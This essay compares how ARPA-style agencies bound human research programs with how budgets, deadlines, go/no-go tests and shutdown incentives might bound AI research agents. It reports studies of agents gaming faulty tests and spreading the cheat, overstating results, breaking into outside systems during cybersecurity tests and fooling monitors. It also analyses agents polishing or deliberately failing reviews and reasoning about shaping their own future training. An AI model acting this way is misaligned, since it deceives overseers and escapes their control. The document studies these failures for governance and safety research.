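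No one ever had to announce that the experiment had failed. Even with excellent targets and milestones, HSARPA's managers would still have needed permission to spend the money on them. ARPA-H is better protected because Congress gives it its own budget. Unlike HSARPA, DARPA has also had decades to build support in Congress and the armed forces.

### Who should be able to stop the work?

An agency needs enough independence to protect a risky program from the department above it, but elected officials should still be able to overrule it. With Total Information Awareness, DARPA could judge whether the software was improving, but Congress had a better claim to decide how much privacy Americans should give up for it. Similarly, voters elected a president who wanted more work on chronic disease, and it would be strange if ARPA-H could ignore him until its programs ended.

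Stopping projects does damage when the reasons have nothing to do with the work. Suppose officials end one project in ten each year for such reasons. A five-year project that passes every test would have a 59% chance of finishing. A good team might prefer a funder that offered less money and more certainty. Teams that did apply would have less reason to worry about their milestones, because meeting them would no longer protect the project.

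In the model by Feng and colleagues, random cancellation can keep contractors honest, but only because the sponsor uses it after a late setback. If a team could lose its funding regardless of what it reports, that risk gives it no extra reason to report truthfully.

When political leaders stop a program, they do less harm if they say what they are stopping and why. In 2003 Congress asked for a report, argued about it in public and passed a law that named the program. In 2025 the public learned of ARPA-H's cancellations from anonymous sources, and HHS gave a reason that would have fitted almost any program. Nobody outside the government can tell whether INDEX and HEROES were weak ideas, poor fits for the agency or out of favour.

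If ARPA-H published its yearly report to Congress on terminated projects, other teams could see whether those projects had failed for reasons they might avoid. The two programs that ended in 2025 don't support Jackson's statement about ending projects that miss their milestones, because HHS gave a different reason for stopping them.

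## Would the same limits bound an AI research agent?

The same limits would only partly bound an AI research agent. An agency could hold an agent to a budget or a deadline more strictly than it holds people, because it can control the computers the agent runs on. Targets and go/no-go decisions would probably be less reliable, because much of their force with people comes from careers, reputations, the law and the slow pace of human work, none of which apply to an AI agent.

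### Ambitious research without an ambitious agent

The reason to try is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can split an open-ended aim into finite programs.
2. Agents limited in goal, time and resources can carry out each program.
3. People, or other limited systems, can choose which program comes next.
4. So ambitious research does not need any single agent with an open-ended aim.

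DARPA and ARPA-H are decent evidence for the first and third premises. THEA's teams work on transplanting an eye, while the director and Congress keep the larger ambition and decide what to fund next. The agencies can't provide evidence for the second premise, because their researchers are people.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, including one that develops new services. Some AI researchers worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories and kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody has a good reason to make "cure cancer" one system's job. Medical research already consists of very different tasks, such as developing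 techniques, running experiments, allocating money and reviewing rivals' proposals. Separate AI systems could do these tasks while doctors, patients and regulators kept their present powers.

Drexler holds that limited systems can still be intelligent. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on the motives of superintelligent AI, gives the example of an arbitrarily intelligent AI whose only goal is to dance the Macarena. The thesis is usually cited as a warning that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it could equally well have small ones. Translation software, for instance, gets better with more knowledge of history, chemistry and sport, but its task is still only to translate the sentence it is given.

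Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* describes how such systems might work together on a task such as developing a drug. Some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan within a schedule and a budget. People guide the choice and can revise the plan as results come in. This is close to how an ARPA agency works, with its competing proposals, reviewers and performers. Four years after his report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the report's abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

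### Is dividing the work the hard part?

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) disputes the first premise. Ngo, an AI researcher, noticed that he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing his comments, and that he kept revising that impression. He doesn't see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it. An AI system might learn its own way of dividing up a problem, but people might then be unable to tell what each part was for, and Drexler's scheme depends on each service having a known task.

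The history of the ARPA agencies partly supports Ngo's view. Program directors at ARPA-E could take 18 months to design a single program. At DARPA, the manager who started work on silicon-germanium may at first have been the only person who knew what all three of his researchers were doing. If choosing and dividing problems is the hardest part of research, then giving AI agents only problems that have already been chosen and divided leaves the hardest part to people.

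But a bounded job can be large. Designing a program is a finite task, and an agent could study an entire disease for six months, deliver a plan and stop. Drexler makes a related point in *The Open Agency Model*: dividing labour does not mean dividing competence, and one very capable model could fill every role. On this view, an agency should limit how long an agent keeps a job and what it may do with the result, but let it understand as much as it can. I think this is a good answer to Ngo's essay-writing example, though it gives up some of the safety that would come from keeping each system ignorant of the rest.

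Some aims, such as understanding the brain, have no testable pieces. Licklider's block grants are a possible precedent for limiting such work. They had broad goals, but the money was finite and ARPA could decline to renew them. An agency could likewise give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing time to explore a question, without setting a target. The agent would have to stop when the time ran out, even though nobody could say whether it had finished.

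### Finite goals and endless checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a finite goal can give an AI system reasons to gather resources without end. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarizes a chapter of his book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, becoming more certain that there are ten always serves its goal better than doing nothing. Drexler mentions the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's older example of a machine that is supposed to play the best possible game of chess and turns everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

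Suppose an agent has to preserve 90% of the nerve cells in a donor eye. It values success at 100 and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Another week on the laboratory's computers would raise its confidence to 99.5%, which adds 0.5 to the expected value. If the agent has to subtract 2 for using the computers that week, it stops. If it subtracts nothing, it keeps checking, and it will have a reason to check again the following week.

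A fixed end date removes much of this problem, because checking after that date can't affect whether the agent met its target in time. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" sets no such date. Even with a deadline, the agent could gain by taking more than its share beforehand. *Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler way for a limited system to expand its role. If people ask an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work.

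Drexler answers that for a task with limited scope and duration, gathering power is a waste of effort. Developers select systems that do the job with few resources, so they will tend to reject those that stray from it. That seems right for the resources developers measure. But an agent that quietly used another department's computers would look unusually efficient if developers counted only the resources recorded as its own. The orthogonality thesis shows that a capable system could have a bounded goal, but not that training will give it one.

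### The pressure to loosen the limits

The third premise leaves the choice of programs to people or to other limited systems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that competition will push people out of such roles. It compares AI systems that only give advice with systems that act on their own. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of the whole process. People also stop adding much as the machines improve. In chess played by human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

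The same arithmetic applies to go/no-go decisions. After the first year of the GALE translation program, DARPA took three months to announce which teams would continue, and the teams kept working in the meantime. If AI agents did the year's work 30 times as fast, they would need about 12 days, and the three-month decision would take up nearly 90% of the total time. If the agents kept working during those three months, they would do more than seven years of work at the human teams' pace before DARPA announced whether they should continue.

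Gwern also expects that systems that take actions will become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. This is a strong argument against limiting AI to answering questions. But ARPA performers already choose their own methods and run their own experiments, so an AI performer with the same freedom would have most of the advantages he describes. The part of his argument that still applies is the pressure to shorten reviews, and eventually to let the agents choose the next program as well.

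Drexler thinks people can resist that pressure when they make strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, he argues, it can also offer people a set of excellent options. He adds that developers should train an AI adviser to predict how well a plan would work if people followed it, and should not reward it for persuading them to do so, because that would encourage it to play down the risks. He admits that companies competing for customers may favour advice that is merely appealing.

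Choosing a program fits Drexler's description well. At DARPA, a manager's pitch takes an hour and the program lasts for years, so removing people from the decision would save almost no time. Go/no-go decisions come more often, and reviewers would be under more pressure to hurry. How much pressure depends largely on the subject. ARPA-H's reviewers would have time to deliberate, because a pig with a printed kidney has to live for months before anyone knows whether the kidney lasts, however quickly it was designed. Software research has few such pauses. DARPA's mission is to prevent technological surprise, so it would find it especially hard to wait for a committee if it believed that a rival had stopped doing so.

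### Small jobs that add up to a large one

Even if all three premises hold, a group of limited agents might behave like one unlimited agent. Ngo argues that the system assigning work to the others would need a broad understanding of the world to combine many services for new tasks, and might have to follow its plans for a very long time. If it had its own goal, it could use the other services to pursue it. Ngo also imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the work of another. The owners remove the executive and give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

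DARPA continues after its individual programs end, which shows that finite programs can make up an open-ended effort, but the agency depends on Congress for its budget. An AI system that allocated research money would similarly need a short term and no power to set its own budget or choose its successor. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the allocator's job among limited services, but somebody would still have to decide how those services fit together.

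Drexler also argues that people can prevent AI systems from conspiring. Collusion is hard among many systems that have different training, information and objectives, especially if each makes a single decision and remembers nothing afterwards. One honest critic may be enough to expose a deceptive plan. If each of ten critics has a 50% chance of spotting the plan, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if the critics are copies of one model and share its blind spots, that chance could be as high as 50%. An agency would be tempted to use copies, because the best available model would usually seem the right choice for every role.

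### What holds people, and what might hold an agent

The table compares four of the ARPA agencies' main controls with possible versions for AI agents.

| Control | Why it works on people | Possible version for an AI agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term limit | They have to find another job | End the session, erase its memory and cancel its access | A copy may continue from saved notes |
| Target | They care about their reputation and usually understand the wider aim | Have outsiders run tests that the agent has not seen | The tests may leave out what people take for granted |
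| Go/no-go decision | They could lose their funding, and fraud is a crime | Let an outside official cut off its computing | The agent may work faster than the official can review |
| Budget | Auditors check the accounts, and hiring takes time | Cap its computing, spending and network access | The agent may find resources outside the cap |

When a manager leaves, the successor brings different ideas and has no loyalty to old projects. Restarting the same AI model provides neither benefit, so an agency that wanted fresh judgement would have to switch to a differently trained model. An agent whose only goal was the result might also lose nothing when its term ended, as long as a copy could take over. DARPA's consultants already preserve knowledge after managers' terms end, and a shared file of notes could do the same for AI agents. However, an agency can erase an agent's memory, unlike a departing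 official's. It would also avoid ARPA-H's trouble finding replacements, so an agent's term could be as short as an afternoon.

Research targets depend on expectations that their wording leaves out. Biologists printing a heart know, even if the contract doesn't say so, that it should keep beating after it has been inspected. Drexler suggests that AI systems could learn such expectations from the vast amount of text in which people approve or disapprove of what others do. That might work well for familiar tasks but less well for an organ nobody has made before. People don't always serve the wider aim either, as Harpy and Strategic Computing showed, so an AI agent would only have to do as well as people have done.

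The budget is the most promising of the four limits. A human team can work unpaid weekends or borrow a colleague's equipment, but an AI agent stops when it has used up its computing time. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that people could impose time and budget limits on a single powerful agent just as easily as on Drexler's collection of systems. That is true, so a funding agency could use a cap with either design. But the cap covers only the resources the agency controls. An agent with internet access might earn money, break into other computers or persuade someone to lend it a computer.

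### Why an agent might polish the demonstration

Suppose an AI agent is developing a new way to grow heart cells and faces a go/no-go test. It values continuing at 10 and being stopped at 0. These numbers describe how it chooses and don't imply that it feels anything. If it works honestly, it has a 0.3 chance of passing, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. It could instead polish the demonstration, for example by choosing conditions in which the cells happen to look good. Polishing subtracts 1 from the value of either outcome and raises the chance of passing to 0.6 without improving the technology. Polishing is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is 2 more than working honestly.

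Polishing benefits the agent when the increase in the chance of passing, multiplied by the difference in value between continuing and stopping, is larger than what the agent gives up to polish. The agency could discourage polishing in three ways. It could use a better test, so that polishing is less effective. If polishing raised the chance of passing only to 0.35, the agent would give up 1 to gain 0.5. The agency could also penalize deception, which would increase what the agent gives up, or try to make the agent value stopping as much as continuing.

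In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) distrust penalties for deception because an agent that still has a reason to deceive people will search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to deceive anyone, and they study the problem with a simple model of an agent and a shutdown button.

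The next table applies their reasoning to the test. It assumes that the agent can also pay 1 to make sure it fails.

| Value of being stopped | Gain from polishing | Gain from failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

If the value of stopping is too low, the agent cheats to pass. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to fail, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do something harmful just to make people press the button. When stopping and continuing are both worth 10, the agent would lose more than it gained from either trick. With continuing still worth 10, any value of stopping between about 6.7 and 13.3 would work. But if the agent found tricks that made it lose only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.7 and 10.3. A more capable agent will probably find tricks with smaller losses, so the values would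 have to match more closely just as the agent became harder to supervise.

People face the same incentive, but many have other work to return to. A professor whose DARPA project ends still has a job and perhaps other grants, so she might value stopping at 7 and have no reason to polish. A start-up with a single contract might value stopping at close to 0.

The balance is hard to set in an AI agent and even harder to maintain. Developers train today's models instead of writing values into them as numbers, so they can't just enter a 10. Even if they could, the value of continuing would change as the research went on. If a breakthrough raised it to 20 while the value of stopping stayed at 10, the agent would again gain 2 by polishing. If a setback cut it to 0, the agent would gain 2 by failing on purpose.

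Soares and colleagues examine a way to make the balance adjust itself, based on work by one of them, Stuart Armstrong. Whenever people stop the agent, it receives the value it would have expected from continuing. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent would give up nothing to change the chance of being stopped. It would also shut down when told to.

The agent would not make any effort to keep its helpers stoppable either. If it were writing software for twenty laboratory robots and adding a stop command would take an extra hour, it would leave the command out, because its compensation makes up for any harm the robots would do by ignoring a shutdown. Soares and colleagues consider this flaw difficult to fix, since it comes from the compensation itself.

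The other flaw is that the agent can raise its own estimate of its reward by arranging to be stopped whenever things go badly. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so simply watching the toss is worth 5. It then builds a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Because it now continues only after heads, the value of continuing is 10, and its compensation for being stopped is therefore also 10. By its own reckoning it gets 10 either way, though the coin is no more likely to land heads. A research agent like this could take a one-in-a-thousand gamble, arrange for officials to stop it if the gamble failed, and count the failure as a success. An ARPA agency would welcome a performer that didn't mind being stopped, but it would still need that performer to care whether the work succeeded.

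*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends the opposite approach of building agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. For research, the agency would also have to keep the agent from getting itself shut down before it had done the work. If failing a go/no-go test led to shutdown, the agent would have a reason to fail on purpose.

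All these proposals depend on people being able to define what counts as stopping. That is easy for a program on one computer, but an agent running a biology laboratory might have animals to feed, cells in incubators and robots halfway through a procedure. Cutting its power could do more damage than letting it finish. Somebody would have to decide in advance which tasks it may complete, how long it may take and who checks that it has stopped.

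## What happens when AI research agents are given targets, stages and stopping rules?

AI agents can work through research in stages and stop when their budget runs out. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they were much worse at abandoning a failing approach, and some cheated or broke into computers unrelated to their task. Nearly all of these tests used software or simulated problems, so any lesson for a program like PRINT, where a pig has to survive with a printed organ, is an inference by analogy.

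### Stages without a go/no-go decision

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a machine learning idea from the first experiment to a finished paper. An AI "experiment progress manager" moves the work through four stages.

| Stage | Work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a simple working version of the idea | The code runs |
| 2 | Tune the settings | Training results settle and the code runs on at least two datasets |
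| 3 | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| 4 | Remove parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out |

In each stage, the system tries many versions of the experiment. A language model then picks the best one, which becomes the starting point for the next stage. DARPA does something similar when it narrows a field of competing teams, though dropping a team is far more expensive than discarding code.

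These rules determine when a stage ends, but not whether the idea deserves another one, so a dull idea can reach stage 4 as long as its code runs. If the experiments in stage 3 finish much sooner than planned, the system suggests making them more complex, so it tends to use the remaining time when an official trying to save time might have stopped there. A language model judges progress within a budget that people set. The system has three of the five limits on an ARPA program. Its limits on time and money are firm, but its power to stop work is weak.

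Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored 6.33 on average, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and would have been accepted if people had written it. The paper reported that a new training technique had not helped much. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better explanation of why anyone should have expected the technique to work.

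One success in three attempts is weak evidence, and peer review is itself noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which another conference, NeurIPS, had two committees judge the same papers. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Later systems have kept the stages. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and gives its coding agent a summary of what has worked and failed so far in the current stage. *EvoScientist* (2026) limits the number of attempts in each of its four stages. It also saves strategies drawn from earlier successes and failures for later use, the kind of record DARPA has often lacked when a manager leaves. The version of The AI Scientist described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) moves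 from one stage to the next without human approval. Stage 4, for example, starts once stage 3 has used up its budget.

Budgets for agents are also much easier to compare than budgets for people. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests a newer system, Station, against The AI Scientist-v2. The experimenters kept adding search steps to the older system until its experiments had run for at least as long as Station's average on the same task. Researchers could use the same approach to run one project many times, with and without go/no-go reviews, to see which version did better. This wasn't possible with ARPA-E's teams, because each could carry out its project only once.

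### A funding agency's own experiment

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in January 2023 and works in much the same spirit as DARPA. In October 2025 it invited proposals for work with "AI Scientists", systems that plan and run experiments. According to ARIA's *AI Scientist*, the agency received 245 applications, its largest response to any call, and doubled the funding from £3 million to £6 million for 12 projects, an average of £500,000 each.

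The projects last nine months. ARIA's *AI in Science* explains that each team takes on one challenge that its system should solve and one that it will probably fail to solve. This is sensible, because a team that chose only easy challenges would reveal little about where its system fails. But the teams are still organisations run by people, so ARIA is applying the usual limits directly to the builders of AI agents and only indirectly to the agents.

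ARIA's other experiment comes closer to organising the agents themselves like a program. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system ARIA built to find hidden rules in virtual worlds. Albert divides the work among several roles. A Theorist proposes hypotheses with different levels of risk, a Director chooses one to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment without altering the plan. The Director can end the run when it judges that the theory is complete, and after 24 hours it must submit its best theory even if it judges that theory incomplete.

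The division into proposals, selection and execution resembles an ARPA program. But ARIA tests one model at a time, so the Director is likely to share the Theorist's blind spots, while an ARPA director has at least some distance from the manager who is asking for money.

Each of the five worlds has about five rules that differ from the laws of chemistry, physics or genetics on Earth, so a model can't rely on memorized answers. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

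The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules. If a model is equally likely to find one, two or three rules in a run, it will find two on average, but its best run out of three will average about 2.7. Counting the best run is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a funder paying for a single run would want the average for one run.

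In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and ARIA deducted points for every experiment. Another experiment was therefore worth running only if it was likely to improve the material enough to outweigh the deduction. This is a practical way to stop an agent from running experiments forever. ARIA also let some versions of Albert write their own software or keep notes on good strategies. These additions helped surprisingly little, and the software sometimes led to long periods of debugging.

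### Research without an automatic score

Agents do well when a computer can check the answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

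Kirgis and colleagues chose questions with no such check. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in AI model credits, extra money for computing and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

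The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. They then dismissed these ideas based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, about 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

In a sense, milestone reviews did catch this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which rejected them in every one of dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and the reviewers could not stop the work or order a new approach. An ARPA program manager would have had much more leverage, but the agents worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether a manager would have rescued either project.

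The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of their model credit spent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. The theoretical worry in the previous section was that an agent would always seek more resources. These agents used too few, and a funder would have paid for two unfinished projects that appeared complete.

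Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably did not cause them. Both models have since been surpassed, and at the rate of progress METR reports, the results could soon be out of date.

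Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test with a clearer target. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

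The models' write-ups overstated their results. Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". For an agency that pays by milestone, this matters at least as much as the 15%, because an official who could have moved the money elsewhere after an honest report of failure may instead fund another phase. Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had a human result to compare with. A manager funding something new would have no such benchmark and would need an outside laboratory to repeat the work.

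Together these tests suggest that agents are better suited to the performer's job than to the program manager's. The agents were strong at engineering and scored well on fixed targets, but were poor at judging when a question had been answered. This is still an inference, because none of these studies tested agents on designing a program.

### Cheating that survives rejection

A go/no-go decision is only as reliable as the test behind it. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, so it did not consider its figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. An official using those figures to decide on a second phase would have been largely guessing.

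*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating passes from one agent to another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed this test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could open a record of their teammates' work and see whether it had been accepted.

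The table gives results from several of the experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

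The AI reviewer did an excellent job by ordinary standards, approving only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat later cheated too. If agents cheated only because cheating was rewarded, such a strict reviewer should have nearly ended it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as a kind of permission, and that any cheat, accepted or not, shows other agents a method. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a cheat was the only example they had of something that passed.

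This makes a wrong "go" decision more harmful than it seemed in the earlier example of ten competing approaches, where passing a bad approach wasted $30 million. Among agents that share their work, it could also spread the trick to the other nine. DARPA encourages its teams to share their work, but an agency running AI agents would have to be more careful, perhaps by recording that an approach had failed without showing the code, though Vaid did not test this.

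Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater with no warning led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. The choice of model also mattered a lot. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, even when they could see an accepted cheat.

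Limiting an AI agent to a short term can be useful, provided its successor gets brief notes instead of the whole conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the bad influence, even though the replacement was a copy of the same model.

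The faulty test resembles a badly chosen milestone, the kind ARPA-E's staff often had to change. When Vaid added a note admitting the fault, cheating among agents shown an accepted cheat fell from 86% to 44% for one model, but only from 95% to 81% for another. Officials should still correct bad milestones, but they can't count on the correction to end cheating that has already spread.

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also lost nothing when a reviewer rejected their work, so the experiments tested whether a label changes behaviour. They did not test whether a real threat to cut off an agent's computing, which a go/no-go decision relies on, would work better.

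### One agent answerable for the whole

A group of agents can produce something harmful even when none of them cheats and each part of their work passes its checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight pieces and handed them out. In the basic version, it could not exchange messages with the coders afterwards, whereas DARPA's managers are in constant contact with their teams.

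In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to select at least 27 of them for treatment. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

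The teams made worse choices than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A manager therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how well the model did alone, or even from how a team had behaved on another task.

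Srinivasan and colleagues then tried requiring a reviewer's approval before each coder's piece counted as finished. This didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software.

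The reason seems to be that agents in a team stuck to their own part of the work. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished system on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

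This is some of the best evidence for applying an ARPA practice to AI agents, because it supports making one person responsible for a whole program. In THEA, for example, somebody has to check whether the teams' separate successes together restore sight. But the comparison is limited because the study covered only Anthropic's models, and its safety lead was another agent working inside the team, whereas an ARPA manager is outside the performers' teams and advises on their funding.

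### Small goals and unlimited means

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had the small, finite goal of retrieving one piece of hidden information from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

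Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond finishing the exercise. They didn't coordinate with other agents or conceal what they had done. This mildly supports the idea that an agent can have a bounded goal. But the models did real harm in pursuit of a task that was worth very little, which is evidence that a bounded goal doesn't keep an agent's methods within bounds.

Anthropic says the models recklessly kept trying to complete the task even when this could hurt someone, and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, for instance by concluding that the real internet was a simulation. One model stopped as soon as it recognised that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued. Another tried to abandon the task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. An agency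 should therefore give every agent a way to report that it is stuck, which would take very little to provide.

The limit on authority was the weakest of the five. The instructions didn't say which systems the models could touch, so the limit depended entirely on the connection being closed, and it was open. When Anthropic reran one of the episodes with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear permissions seem to help, but they weren't enough for Claude Mythos 5, which behaved worst. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

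Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. A research agent will often need to read papers, search databases and order supplies, so an agency would have to control what the agent does online, not just whether it is connected.

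ARIA ran into a harmless version of the same problem. In early runs of Albert, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes looked there for the answers instead of doing experiments. This compromised the test, although reading earlier results would be good practice in ordinary research. ARIA solved the problem by sealing off each run rather than relying on asking the agents to ignore the logs.

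Oversight that depends on an agent's own account is also fragile. When Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents, its newest ones, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. A program manager who judged a team only by its progress reports could be misled in the same way.

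### After the run ends

A deadline works best on an agent that places no value on what happens afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs that AI agents aren't always like this. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, saw in transcripts of routine tests that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training material and so influence how later models behaved, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

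In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. For instance, it might avoid a bad action because training could reinforce the habit. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that it keeps those goals and can pursue them later. The transcripts don't show GLM-5.3 doing this. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's efforts to work out what its training rewarded.

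The finding weakens the comparison between an agent's deadline and a program manager's. A manager who leaves DARPA can't shape the character of the next one, but an agent might if its work helps train its successor, so ending its run would not necessarily end its influence. A research agency could reduce the risk by keeping the records of finished projects out of training. Højmark and Newman also want evaluators to look for this kind of reasoning throughout a model's training, not only in the finished model.
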